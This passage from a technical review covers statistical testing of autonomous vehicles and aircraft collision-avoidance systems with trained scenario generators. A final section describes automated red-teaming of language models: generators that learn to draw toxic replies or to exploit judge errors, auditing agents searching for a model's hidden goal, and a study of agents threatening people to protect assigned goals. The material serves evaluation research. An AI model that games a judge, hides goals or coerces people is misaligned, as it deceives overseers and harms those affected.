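The unequal weights also make each generated crash less informative about the failure rate. At the raw crash rate, 91,000 tests contain about 290 crashes, which would give a precision of about 10% if they all had the same weight. With unequal weights, they give a precision of only 30%, the same as about 30 crashes in natural traffic.

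Feng and colleagues then tested a second car model, AV-II, with the same generator and no retraining. The estimate was again accurate and took about a thousandth of the tests. This use demands more of a generator than the one in the previous section's transfer table, because it has to give the correct failure rate, not just produce a high share of failures. Two car models are too few to show how different a car can be before the method stops working.

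### The test-track trials

The team also tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on a highway track and an urban track in Michigan. A computer simulated all the other traffic and sent the virtual vehicles' positions to the car. The car reacted as if they were on the track, but a collision with one caused no damage.

The estimates reached 30% precision after about 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one, while natural traffic would have required about 25 million and 21 million. These reductions, each by a factor of over 100,000, are the largest in the paper. But the researchers had replaced the traffic model built from recordings with a simpler one, because the full model would still have required around 10,000 laps, too many for an academic group.

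The trials show that the method can run with a real car and produce a stable estimate, but they can't confirm that the estimate is right, because nobody can drive 25 million laps for comparison. Because the traffic was simplified, the crash rates also don't describe how this car would perform on Michigan's roads.

### When the surrogate misses a failure mode

An unbiased method can still mislead. In an invented example, a car has two failure modes, A and B, which occur in ordinary driving with probabilities of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵ and always cause a crash, so the true failure rate is 4 × 10⁻⁵. The surrogate fails only in A, so the generator draws A half the time and otherwise samples from ordinary driving.

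| | Natural probability | Probability in the test | Weight of each crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode A | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | about 0.5 | 0.00002 |
| Mode B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 |

In a campaign of 10,000 tests, the car crashes in A about 5,000 times, which contributes 1 × 10⁻⁵ to the estimated failure rate. B never occurs in about 86% of campaigns. Their estimate is about 1 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the true rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵, with a 90% confidence interval that extends less than 2% either side. A single occurrence of B adds 2/10,000, which raises the estimate to about 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, roughly five times the true rate. The estimates average out to exactly the true rate over many campaigns, but any single campaign is unlikely to produce an estimate near it.

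The usual stopping rule makes this worse. A team that stops when the interval is within 30% of the estimate can do so after about 30 tests, when the chance of having seen B is about one in 2,200. Ordinary random testing would be less likely to mislead the team. In 10,000 random tests there is a 67% chance of no crash, and in that case the team would correctly report only that the rate is probably below 3 × 10⁻⁴.

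If the team kept testing until it had measured B to 30% precision, it would need about 1.1 million tests with this generator, compared with about 750,000 in natural traffic, because half the generator's tests go to a failure mode that the team has already measured.

### Several surrogates, refitted during testing

Adding a surrogate that fails in B solves the problem in this example. If the generator draws A and B a quarter of the time each and samples from the natural distribution the rest of the time, the weights become 0.00004 for A and 0.00012 for B. Running 10,000 tests then gives an estimate within about 2% of the true rate.

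Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, combine surrogates in this way and adjust the mixture to suit the tested car. Each surrogate j supplies a prediction Q_j, the chance of a crash after a given action in a given state. The combined prediction is

α₁Q₁ + α₂Q₂ + … + α_JQ_J

where the α values are zero or more and add up to 1. They start out equal. The method then refits them as follows:

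1. It starts a run from a state that at least one surrogate marks as dangerous.
2. It favours actions that are common in traffic and for which the tested car's results differ most from the combined prediction, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.
3. It updates a table of the car's own crash probabilities, but only for dangerous states.
4. It chooses the α values that bring the combined prediction closest to this table, and repeats until they stop changing much.

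The generator then uses the final mixture to estimate the crash rate. Fitting three α values takes far less data than learning the car's crash probability in every state.

Yang and colleagues tested this on overtaking. The tested car passes two vehicles and may hit the rear one from behind if that vehicle pulls out to overtake the one in front. Each run lasts up to 20 seconds and involves over 1,400 variables. The three surrogates had normal, aggressive and conservative driving styles.

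With only the conservative surrogate, the estimate for the first tested car did not converge to the true crash rate. This surrogate avoids crashes that the tested car doesn't, so the generator rarely produced the scenarios that lead to them. With all three surrogates in equal shares, the estimates for all three tested cars converged to their true crash rates. Refitting the shares then reduced the number of tests needed for 30% precision.

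| Tested car | Natural traffic | Equal shares | Refitted shares | Final shares (normal, aggressive, conservative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as the normal surrogate | 123 million | 4.46 million | 2.78 million | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 |
| Same model, recalibrated | 70 million | 1.94 million | 1.52 million | 0.82, 0.16, 0.02 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 157 million | 5.74 million | 3.67 million | 0.65, 0.02, 0.33 |

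Refitting was worth doing because it saved between 22% and 38% of the tests and took at most 49,000 extra runs. But most of the benefit came from the equal mixture, which already needed about 30 times fewer tests than natural traffic and, more importantly, gave the right answer where the single surrogate had not.

The first two cars were easy cases because each was the same as one of the surrogates or a variation on it. The third, which learned to drive by itself, is a better test. The method still assumes that the surrogates together mark every state that is dangerous for the tested car. If they all miss one, the table keeps a crash probability of zero for that state, and refitting can't correct it. Yang and colleagues state this assumption and recommend choosing surrogates that differ widely.

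### Earlier versions of the same agent

Earlier versions of the tested system can also serve as surrogates. A system that learns by trial and error fails often early in training, and some of those failures may resemble the rare ones that remain. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to a simulated racing car that had to avoid walls and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After 300,000 episodes of training, a typical fully trained humanoid fell only once in 110,000 episodes, so falls after training gave too little data to learn from.

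A network trained on the failures of weaker versions of the system predicts f(x), the chance of failure from starting situation x. To choose a test, the testers draw a situation from the natural distribution and accept it with probability √f(x). The square root gives the lowest variance of the estimated failure rate when the same situation can end in either success or failure. If one situation fails 1% of the time and an equally common one always fails, the testers use the second ten times as often, whereas accepting with probability f(x) would make them use it a hundred times as often.

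For the racing car, 750 episodes gave a 95% chance of estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three. Random testing needed 11,000, or about 14 times as many. For the humanoid, the estimate took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000, a 34-fold reduction. Finding a single failure took far fewer episodes than estimating the rate, because the search could focus on one weakness while the estimate had to account for all of them. For the typical humanoid, it took 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing.

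Uesato and colleagues measured the true failure rates separately, using 5 million random episodes for the racing car and 20 million for the humanoid. These episodes give stronger evidence of accuracy than the roughly 37 crashes in the 2023 driving benchmark, and they would probably have exposed a common failure mode that the predictor had missed.

They acknowledge that if the predictor underrates some failures, a short campaign will often underestimate the failure rate. As one safeguard, they suggest running random testing alongside the guided method and using the random result if it contains at least several failures. At worst, this doubles the testing effort. It wouldn't help much in the invented example, where 10,000 random tests contain 0.4 crashes on average, so the team would nearly always use the guided estimate that had missed B.

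The method also assumes that the weaker versions fail in related ways. One comparison method replayed starting situations that had caused failures in training. For one humanoid, none of these made the agent fall, although it still fell from other positions.

### Newer methods

In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) offer two ways to correct a surrogate during testing. When tests are plentiful, they keep training the network that predicts failures. When tests are scarce, they refit a mixture of such networks, using importance weights to correct for how the generator chose the tests.

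The experiments compared a mixture of three networks with a retrained network on two multi-agent games and a two-legged walker. After 10,000 tests, the mixture predicted failures better in all three environments. But one of its networks came from the tested agent, so the method only had to identify the right one. The experiments also measured how well the networks predicted failures, but didn't estimate a failure rate.

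The paper points out that natural sampling with a fixed probability will eventually cover every failure state, but this guarantee requires unlimited tests. In the example above, half the tests came from natural traffic, and 86% of campaigns still missed the more common failure mode.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests for independent safety assessment. One checks basic skills in set scenarios, much like a driving test. The other also uses importance sampling, to estimate the crash rate in simulated traffic with some dangerous manoeuvres added. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which describes the same framework, uses a model of human driving as the surrogate because an outside assessor can't inspect the internal workings of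 a company's car.

A human model is a neutral choice when the assessor has to test cars from several companies, but an automated car may fail in situations that people handle easily. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If a human driver would have coped in those situations, the generator would not make them more common. The assessor would then meet them only at their natural rate, and would need almost as many tests as before to measure them.

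### How common is each scenario on the road?

Every weight includes p(x), so an error in the naturalistic distribution carries over into the estimate. If a cut-in happens once in 50,000 runs but the model assigns it a probability of one in 100,000, its contribution to the failure rate is half what it should be. Running more tests makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error. When Feng and colleagues call their 2023 results unbiased, they mean that the results match simulated natural traffic on average. The simulated traffic may still differ from traffic on real roads.

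The 2021 traffic model shows how much can be missing. Its 186 million data points all came from highway driving on dry roads in daylight, and they contained only about 14,000 lane changes. By the 3/n rule from the first section, a kind of lane change that never appears among those 14,000 could still account for up to about one in 4,700 lane changes. A model that copies the recorded frequencies would give it a probability of zero. The 2021 model also held each vehicle's speed constant during a lane change, so it could never produce a driver who brakes while cutting in.

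The researchers checked that model by comparing its speeds and gaps with those in the recordings, which provides little evidence about the rare behaviour that leads to crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* reports a more relevant check, in which the simulated traffic produced realistic rates and types of crashes. Crash statistics from human traffic still can't show how people will drive near automated cars, which they may treat differently from human-driven ones.

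### Failures that no surrogate shares

Testers can't list the failures that every surrogate misses, but they can estimate an upper bound on how common those failures are. In the invented example, about 5,000 of the 10,000 tests came from natural traffic. If none of those 5,000 ended in a crash other than A, the combined rate of all other failures is below 3/5,000, or 6 × 10⁻⁴, with 95% confidence. The team should therefore report a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ for A and an upper bound of 6 × 10⁻⁴ for all other failures combined.

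This result is much less precise than a failure rate accurate to 2%, but it includes the true value. The team would need 300,000 natural tests without another failure to bring the limit for the rest down to 1 × 10⁻⁵. B would occur nine times on average in that many tests, so the team would almost certainly discover it.

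## Comparing systems and versions on generated scenarios

Testers who have an accurate failure rate for each of two systems can compare the rates. More often, they have a set of generated scenarios and count how many each system fails. If the generator trained against only one of the systems, comparing these counts can rank the systems in the wrong order.

### How a one-sided set gives a false ranking

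Suppose cars A and B crash equally often in ordinary traffic. One team trains a generator against A and keeps 100 of its scenarios. A fails 60 of these and B fails 15, so B appears four times as safe. A second team trains the same kind of generator against B, and on its scenarios A appears four times as safe.

| Scenarios | A's failures | B's failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 made against A | 60 | 15 |
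| 100 made against B | 15 | 60 |
| 100 made against neither | 10 | 10 |

Both teams counted correctly, but each generator searched for one car's weaknesses, most of which the other car doesn't share. The AdvSim results described earlier include a real case, in which the driving system PLT collided more often than P3 in scenarios made for PLT but less often in scenarios made for P3.

A fair comparison needs all three rows. The team gives the generator the same training budget and starting situations against each car, runs both cars on every set, and reports each result separately. Totals can mislead if the sets differ in size. With 200 scenarios made against A and 100 made against B, A would have 135 failures and B 90, even though neither car has changed.

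A neutral set of scenarios for comparing systems A and B can come from random traffic or from a generator trained against a third system that shares little with either. To learn which car would crash less often on the road, the team needs scenarios drawn from the distribution of real-world driving, or weighted to match it.

If B has fewer failures in every row, including the row of scenarios made against B, a one-sided set can't explain the difference, so the team has good evidence that B handles this kind of scenario better. The neutral set usually needs to be the largest because failures are rarer there. With 100 scenarios, the difference between 12 failures and 6 could easily be due to chance.

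### Searching for failures that only one system has

A developer replacing an old system may care less about the ranking than about the situations where the new system does worse. To find these, the developer can search for failures of the new system and replay each one on the old system. But the search doesn't use the old system's results, so it may keep returning failures that both systems share.

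Lee and colleagues extended adaptive stress testing to search for the differences directly, and call this differential stress testing. They run two simulators in parallel, which are identical except that one contains the tested system and the other a baseline system. At each step, tree search picks one random seed and gives it to both simulators, so the surroundings behave identically until the two systems respond differently. The generator's reward has three parts:

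- R_E if the tested system fails, or −d₁ if it doesn't
- −R_E if the baseline fails, or +d₂ if it doesn't
- the log probabilities of the disturbances in both simulators at each step

Here d₁ and d₂ are the miss distances of the tested system and the baseline. Suppose R_E is 10,000 and the distances are in feet. Leaving out the log probabilities, the rewards are:

| Tested system | Baseline | Reward |
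|---|---|---|
| Fails | Misses by 800 feet | 10,800 |
| Misses by 300 feet | Misses by 800 feet | 500 |
| Fails | Fails | 0 |
| Misses by 300 feet | Fails | −10,300 |

A run in which both systems fail earns less than one in which neither fails but the tested system comes closer to failing. As in ordinary adaptive stress testing, R_E must be large compared with the distances. If it were only 1,000, the failure in the first row would earn 1,800, while a run in which the tested system missed by 300 feet and the baseline by 3,000 would earn 2,700.

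### ACAS X against TCAS

Lee and colleagues used this method to compare a prototype of ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS. They ran a search of 3,000 iterations from each of 2,700 starting situations with two aircraft, and kept the ten paths with the highest reward from each search. They then swapped the two systems and repeated the experiment.

| System that fails | Baseline that doesn't | Failing paths, out of 27,000 | Starting situations they came from |
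|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

Lee and colleagues found it reassuring that the search returned 39% more failures for TCAS, because random simulations had also shown ACAS X to be safer. Counting starting situations is better than counting paths, since several paths from the same start may be small variations on one encounter. But even the count of starting situations is weak evidence, because if both systems were equally likely to fail, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 10 would happen by chance about 5% of the time.

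A larger sample still wouldn't show which system is safer overall, because the search avoids failures that both systems share, and each path counts once, however likely it is. The three ACAS X failures that Lee and colleagues describe in detail have probability densities ranging from 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. A system with ten extremely rare weaknesses would therefore look worse than one with a single common weakness.

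Tests on shared sets of encounters are much better evidence of overall safety. Lee and colleagues reprint results from three such sets, each containing between 100,000 and 75 million encounters. ACAS X had 17%, 20% and 54% fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS. The 54% comes from a set of unusually dangerous encounters, about 4% of which ended in a near mid-air collision when aircraft used TCAS. The size of the advantage therefore depends on the choice of set, even when the set favours neither system.

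The differential search helps find what the safer system does worse. In one encounter, two aircraft were climbing and descending towards each other at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X instructed both to level off, but they couldn't do so in time and crossed in altitude. It then strengthened its instructions in the same direction, which brought the aircraft back together. TCAS gave no instructions, and the aircraft passed safely. In two other examples, TCAS avoided the near mid-air collision by giving its instructions earlier.

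Lee and colleagues explain that ACAS X tends to alert late, which reduces unnecessary alerts but can leave too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. On one set of encounters, ACAS X gave 52% fewer alerts than TCAS. Its designers can use the failures to judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

The reverse search found that TCAS sometimes changed its instructions at the wrong moment. In one case, two aircraft approached nearly head-on at the same altitude. The first instructions came just as they crossed in altitude, so following them brought the aircraft closer together. TCAS then reversed the instructions, but because the pilots took time to respond, the aircraft crossed twice more and had a near mid-air collision on the third crossing. ACAS X gave its instructions slightly earlier and did not change them.

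The same seed can produce different pilot behaviour in the two simulators once the aircraft are in different states, so part of the difference in outcome may come from the pilots. Engineers can check this by replaying the pilots' intended manoeuvres from one simulator in the other.

The method also depends on runs that repeat exactly. Suppose each system independently fails a scenario in 30% of runs because the simulator is nondeterministic. In 21% of paired runs, the tested system will fail and the baseline won't, even though there is no difference between them.

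### Retesting after a repair

A developer can also use the previous version of a system as the baseline, to look for failures that an update has introduced. Lee and colleagues suggest this, although their experiments compare two products rather than two versions of one. Even after a trivial update, there will be some scenarios in which the new version narrowly fails to avoid a crash and the old one narrowly avoids it. The team should therefore also search for scenarios in which only the old version fails. If these are equally easy to find, the update may have changed which scenarios cause failures without making failures more common.

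The simplest test of a repair is to rerun the scenarios that prompted it. Suppose a generator found 200 scenarios that version 1 fails, and version 2 passes them all. The generator never searched for failures in version 2, so the team still doesn't know whether the repair introduced new ones.

To find out, the team trains a new generator against each version several times, with the same budget each time. If the generators need about 2,000 runs to find a first failure in version 1 and 2,200 in version 2, the repair has removed the known failures but others are nearly as easy to find. If they need 20,000 runs for version 2, failures have become harder to find. The number of runs doesn't measure how often the car will crash, because the repair may have removed a failure that rarely happens on the road, like the cut-in in heavy rain in the first section.

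A fixed set also becomes less informative each time the team uses it to choose a repair. Suppose the engineers try 20 repairs, and each version fails 20% of all scenarios of a certain kind, though not the same ones. On a set of 100 such scenarios, the number of failures will typically differ from 20 by about four. If the results vary independently, the best of the 20 versions will have about 13 failures on average. The team will think it has removed a third of the failures, but the chosen version only happened to suit this set and still fails 20% of all such scenarios.

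Testing on a held-back set, which nobody uses while choosing repairs, would reveal the mistake. On 100 new scenarios of the same kind, the chosen version would fail about 20 again. The held-back set has to differ enough from the first one. If a generator has produced 500 versions of the same cut-in and the team holds back 100 at random, a repair for that one cut-in will pass both sets. Holding back whole failure modes, or using scenarios from a separately trained generator, is better.

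The held-back set becomes less reliable too if the team tests every repaired version on it and drops the ones that do badly. One advantage of generated scenarios over recorded crashes is that the team can make a new set when this happens.

### Training and testing with the same generator

A driving system trained on generated scenarios can overfit to the generator. Testing it with the same generator then makes it look safer than it is. Suppose a car crashes in 30% of the scenarios from each of two generators, G and H. After developers train it on scenarios from G, it crashes in 10% of scenarios from G and 25% of those from H. If they test only with G, they will report a two-thirds reduction in crashes, although the reduction with H is only one-sixth.

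*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) tests for this problem. Its method, ADV-0, trains a driving policy and a generator in turn, so that the generator keeps looking for weaknesses as the policy improves. It works as follows:

1. A model of real traffic proposes several paths for another vehicle in a recorded scene.
2. A quick calculation compares each path with the driving policy's recent paths in that scene and estimates J, the total reward the policy would earn.
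3. ADV-0 picks one path at random, with a probability proportional to exp(−J/τ), and the policy trains against it. A low value of τ nearly always picks the path with the lowest J, while a high value makes the choice almost random.
4. At intervals, ADV-0 compares pairs of paths and adjusts the traffic model so that it is more likely to propose the one with the lower J. A penalty stops the model from moving too far from real traffic.

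J also includes progress and comfort, so the generator can be rewarded for making the car stall at a junction as well as for making it crash. Many other generators target only collisions.

The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a crash for each of the paper's policies. Each column is a way of training, and each row is a source of test scenarios. CAT is the sampling method from the earlier section on overfitting. No policy in the table trained on scenarios from SAGE.

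| Test scenarios | Trained with ADV-0 | Trained with CAT | Trained with a simple rule | Trained on recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 15.9% | 18.3% | 20.1% | 20.9% |
| ADV-0 | 28.9% | 33.2% | 33.1% | 37.4% |
| CAT | 27.1% | 31.3% | 31.1% | 36.8% |
| SAGE | 26.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 33.9% |
| Simple rule | 21.7% | 26.1% | 27.9% | 31.0% |

The ADV-0 policies crashed least in every row. Their lead over the CAT policies was 4.3 points on ADV-0's own scenarios and between 4.2 and 4.4 points on those from CAT, SAGE and the simple rule. Leads of this size are probably not due to chance, because each figure is an average over 30 training runs (six learning algorithms with five random seeds each). If the policies had overfitted to ADV-0, their lead should have been clearly larger on its own scenarios.

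However, that test was slightly easier than it looks. Rewards given elsewhere in the paper indicate that the ADV-0 row used the generator without the adjustments in step 4. Policies trained with the adjustments led those trained without them by 3.6 points of reward on the unadjusted generator and by 4.5 on the adjusted one. The wider lead could be a small sign of overfitting, but results varied by about 1 to 2 points between training runs.

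The table doesn't support the paper's claim that policies trained by other methods often do well against their own generator and worse against unfamiliar ones. The CAT policies did no better than the policies trained with the simple rule on CAT's scenarios, and did better than them on the rule's scenarios. The two cars in the earlier study by Nie and colleagues did show the claimed pattern. It is therefore unclear how common this form of overfitting is, and developers will have to test for it in each case.

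The paper also tested the policies on dangerous scenes from real recordings, such as those where the time to collision fell below 0.4 seconds. With traffic that reacted to the car, the ADV-0 policies had near misses in 63% of scenes, compared with 83% for CAT and 74% for the simple rule. But near misses here exclude collisions, so a policy could also lower its rate by crashing more. The ADV-0 policies crashed less in the general test on recorded traffic, which makes this explanation less likely.

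All these tests used one simulator, MetaDrive, and scenes from one collection of recordings. The other generators were new to the ADV-0 policies, but the roads and the physics were not. According to the paper, the method is also limited because training depends on a high-fidelity simulator and it doesn't yet extend to camera images.

The quick calculation in step 2 also ignores how the car would react to the new path. Compared with 12,800 full simulations in which the car did react, it ranked pairs of paths correctly 80% of the time. The car's average reward was 29.9 on paths chosen by the quick calculation and 27.6 on those chosen by full simulation, so the quick calculation made the attacks somewhat weaker.

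The paper also derives a lower bound on the policy's performance in real traffic. It is the performance against the generator minus

(√2 γV / (1 − γ)) × √D

where V is the highest possible total reward and D measures how far the generator has moved from the original traffic model. With γ at 0.99, a common choice, the amount to subtract is 140 × V × √D. Unless D is below about 0.00005, this is more than the highest possible reward, and the bound guarantees nothing. The crash rates are therefore much better evidence for ADV-0 than the theory.

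### Small fixed test sets

A regulator or independent tester may be able to run only 10 or 20 tests of each car on a real track. That is too few to estimate a crash rate from random scenarios. If a car crashes in 0.3% of cut-ins, 10 random cut-ins have a 97% chance of producing no crash. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (Li, Yang et al., 2024) proposes choosing a small fixed set of scenarios that gives a good estimate of the crash rate for many different cars.

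Each test stands for the scenarios most similar to it, and its weight is the share of ordinary driving that those scenarios make up. Suppose one test represents 0.2% of cut-ins and another 0.1%. If the car crashes in these two tests and passes the rest, its estimated crash rate is 0.3%. *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a second version of the method, which uses the results of surrogates to train a neural network to judge which scenarios are similar.

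Both versions choose the tests using a family of surrogates whose true crash rates are known. For each possible set of scenarios, a program calculates the error in the estimated crash rate for every surrogate. It then adjusts the scenarios to make the largest of these errors as small as possible. The cars being compared have no influence on this choice, and all of them later take the same tests.

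The family consists of four surrogates, which are versions of a standard car-following model ranging from conservative to aggressive, and all mixtures of them. In a mixture, the chance of crashing in each scenario is a weighted average of the four surrogates' chances, so the error in the mixture's estimated crash rate is also a weighted average of their errors. Therefore, if the real car belongs to the family, the error in its estimated crash rate can't be larger than the worst error among the four surrogates.

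For a set of ten scenarios, Li and colleagues calculated a maximum error of 1.49 × 10⁻⁴. They checked this limit on 1,000 mixtures with crash rates between 4.62 × 10⁻⁴ and 4.90 × 10⁻³, and every estimate was within it. For the mixture with the lowest crash rate, the limit is about 32% of the true rate.

Real cars are unlikely to belong to the family. Where the four surrogates disagree about a scenario, a mixture of them crashes with a probability between 0 and 1. But a car that always responds the same way either crashes in a scenario or doesn't, so it can belong to the family only if it crashes in exactly the same scenarios as one of the surrogates. Both papers acknowledge that their test cars may not fit the family and give an extended bound for this case. However, the bound includes the unknown difference between the car and the surrogates, so a tester can't calculate it in advance.

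The main experiments tested three cars that were not among the surrogates. The table gives the average error with ten scenarios, as a percentage of each car's true crash rate.

| True crash rate | Random traffic | Evenly spread scenarios | First version | Version with the neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.97 × 10⁻³ | 194% | 97% | 36% | 20% |
| 1.42 × 10⁻³ | 197% | 100% | 40% | 27% |
| 6.64 × 10⁻⁴ | 199% | 116% | 75% | 31% |

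With ten tests, the error was 20% to 31%, much lower than with the alternatives. The average errors, between 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ and 6.1 × 10⁻⁴, were still above the guaranteed limit of 1.49 × 10⁻⁴ for cars within the family.

The method would usually rank these three cars correctly, because each has about twice the crash rate of the next. But the result depends on which set the optimisation produces. Over 1,000 repetitions, the 99th-percentile error was between 36% and 60% of the true rate. Errors this large could reverse the order of two cars if one estimate was too high and the other too low. Using the same set for both cars may make this less likely, since their errors may go in the same direction.

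The experiments covered only cut-ins, described by the gap and the difference in speed when the other car changes lanes. The three test cars also used the same car-following model as the surrogates, with different settings. A car with learned driving software could fail in cut-ins where all four surrogates are safe. This is the surrogate mismatch described in the previous section, but testing is even less likely to reveal it here because the method runs few tests on such cut-ins.

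Manufacturers could also learn a fixed set of ten scenarios and adjust their cars to pass all of them. The estimated crash rate would then be zero however the cars behaved elsewhere. The optimisation produces a different set from each random starting point, so a regulator could keep the tests secret and use a new set each year, giving the same set to every car in that year's comparison.

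## Testing language models with trained generators

Fixed tests find fewer failures over time in language models too. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, report that models released within a year of a February 2024 test set scored almost perfectly on it. A generator trained with reinforcement learning could still find failures of the same kind in newer models.

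Here the tested system is a language model, or an agent that uses one to carry out tasks with tools such as email. A scenario is a prompt, a conversation or a task. The generator is usually a second language model that writes the user's side, and a third model judges the tested model's reply, giving a score that becomes the generator's reward. The judge can be wrong because whether a reply is insulting or misleading depends on its meaning, whereas a driving simulator can detect a collision from the positions of two cars.

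The usual objective, as Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, write it, is to maximise the average of

R(y) − β [log π(x) − log π_ref(x)]

where x is the prompt, y the reply and R(y) the judge's score. The generator π writes x with probability π(x), and an ordinary language model would write it with probability π_ref(x). The second term, weighted by β, keeps the generator from writing gibberish. It resembles the probability term in adaptive stress testing, but π_ref reflects how likely a text is given that model's training data, which is different from how often users send it.

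### Rewarding varied prompts

Generators trained this way end up repeating a few prompts, just as driving generators end up repeating one failure mode. Hong and colleagues added two novelty rewards. One falls when a prompt shares short runs of words with earlier prompts, and the other falls when its embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) is close to those of earlier prompts. They also added a bonus for randomness. In a task where the tested model continued film reviews, the new rewards produced much more varied prompts than plain reinforcement learning and about as many toxic replies. In tasks where the tested model followed instructions, they produced both more varied prompts and more toxic replies.

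A generator can make its prompts look new in many easy ways. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a generator could raise its diversity score by padding prompts with arbitrary text, so they penalised length. They also ran Hong and colleagues' method, which scored higher on diversity than plain reinforcement learning, but its prompts looked "fairly uniform to the human eye". *DiveR-CT* (2024) found that novelty rewards based on past prompts help at first but degrade as training continues.

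Beutel and colleagues get variety from a list of goals instead. A language model writes thousands of specific goals, each with a yes-or-no question for the judge. The generator makes several attempts at each goal it receives and is rewarded for changing its style between attempts. To compare style alone, a program removes the part of each prompt's embedding that reflects the goal.

Agents without such training have a similar problem. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent questioned a model to find its hidden goal. It fixated on early hypotheses and succeeded in 13% of runs. Pooling the findings of many parallel agents raised the success rate to 42%.

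### The judge as a second target

Beutel and colleagues trained each of their generators three times and tested them on GPT-4 Turbo. One judge, a moderation model, classified whether a reply was unsafe in general, and another assessed whether it met the particular goal. Higher diversity scores mean more varied prompts.

| Method | Unsafe, by the moderation model | Goal met, by the goal-specific judge | Diversity |
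|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 1% | Not given | 0.24 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0% | 0.02 |
| Novelty rewards | 69% | 1% | 0.08 |
| Goal-specific reward, trained on one attempt | 89% | 15% | 0.11 |
| Trained on several attempts | 86% | 3% | 0.15 |
| Trained on several attempts, varied style | 79% | 3% | 0.14 |

The zero for plain reinforcement learning is unsurprising, because only the moderation model scored that generator in training. The generators in the last three rows were rewarded with the average of the two judges' scores, so one that satisfied the moderation model without meeting the goal still received half the maximum reward. Beutel and colleagues found that this often happened. Multiplying the scores would have given such a generator no reward, but a new generator would then rarely have received any. In another task, where the goal-specific judge was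 the only one, the trained generators succeeded in 32% to 42% of attempts.

None of this proves that either judge was wrong, but the results of Hong and colleagues contain what look like outright errors. Their generator found 196 prompts that drew replies classified as toxic from a Llama 2 chat model, which had produced none on a standard set of prompts. The four examples in the main text, however, are harmless questions with polite, muddled answers that are mostly not toxic. The classifier gives the highest score, a 94% probability of being toxic, to a reply explaining that becoming a doctor isn't realistic for a language model. Another reply, that a Chinese cook has no personal life, could pass as demeaning. The count of 196 is therefore unreliable until people have read the replies.

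A generator can learn to cause such classifier errors. Suppose the classifier's score is the reward, and one question reliably draws a harmless reply that scores 0.94. Another question draws real abuse half the time, which scores 1, and otherwise scores 0. Training favours the first question because its average reward is 0.94, compared with 0.5 for the second. The generator is then overfitting to the classifier, and its prompts may stop scoring highly once someone changes the classifier, even if the tested model stays the same.

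The generator first has to find the error often enough to learn from it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measures, before training, how often a judge accepts various kinds of wrong answer, to predict which ones a model will learn to exploit. The paper trains models that answer questions, but the arithmetic applies to generators too. If 4% of answers use a trick and the judge accepts 10% of those, one answer in 250 is rewarded for the trick. With 250 answers per training step, the model receives about 300 undeserved rewards in 300 steps. That is roughly the number at which a model exploited a judge built for the experiment. Before training, testers can run their own judge on a few thousand harmless replies and see which kinds it flags.

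### Checking the verdicts

People should read a random sample of the replies the judge flags. If a generator returns 2,000 flagged replies and readers confirm 60 in a sample of 100, the judge probably flagged between about 1,000 and 1,400 correctly. Readers need to repeat the check late in training, because the generator drifts towards whatever the judge gets wrong. They should also read some unflagged replies to find out what the judge misses.

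Rechecking with a second judge takes less work. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) used a small Llama model as the judge and had a larger one recheck 52 high-scoring replies. The small judge had labelled 46 of them harmful, and the larger one agreed on 34 of those (74%). They agreed on 18 out of 21 for cybercrime but 5 out of 10 for copyright. The two judges agreed 96% of the time on whether the tested model had refused, so they differed mainly on what counts as harm.

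The two judges come from the same family and may share mistakes. *AdversaBench* (2026) uses several judges, saving a failure if they all agree and sending split decisions to another model. As with simulators, this catches errors that only one judge makes but not those they share.

Judges do much better when the failure is clearly defined. *EvilGenie* (2025) tests whether models cheat on programming problems. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 as judge produced one false positive and no known false negatives. Many judges made mistakes on a problem that contained an incorrect test case.

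Agents are easier to test in one respect, because a program can record what they do. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), fixed rules decide whether an agent's action takes effect, much as a driving simulator detects a collision. But the rules can establish only that a message was sent. Deciding whether it was a threat still takes judgment, and three of the study's five disagreements over verdicts involved a polite request that the judge had counted as a threat. Testers also have to decide how to count attempts, since the models sometimes tried a harmful action early on and then refused.

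### Replaying prompts on other models

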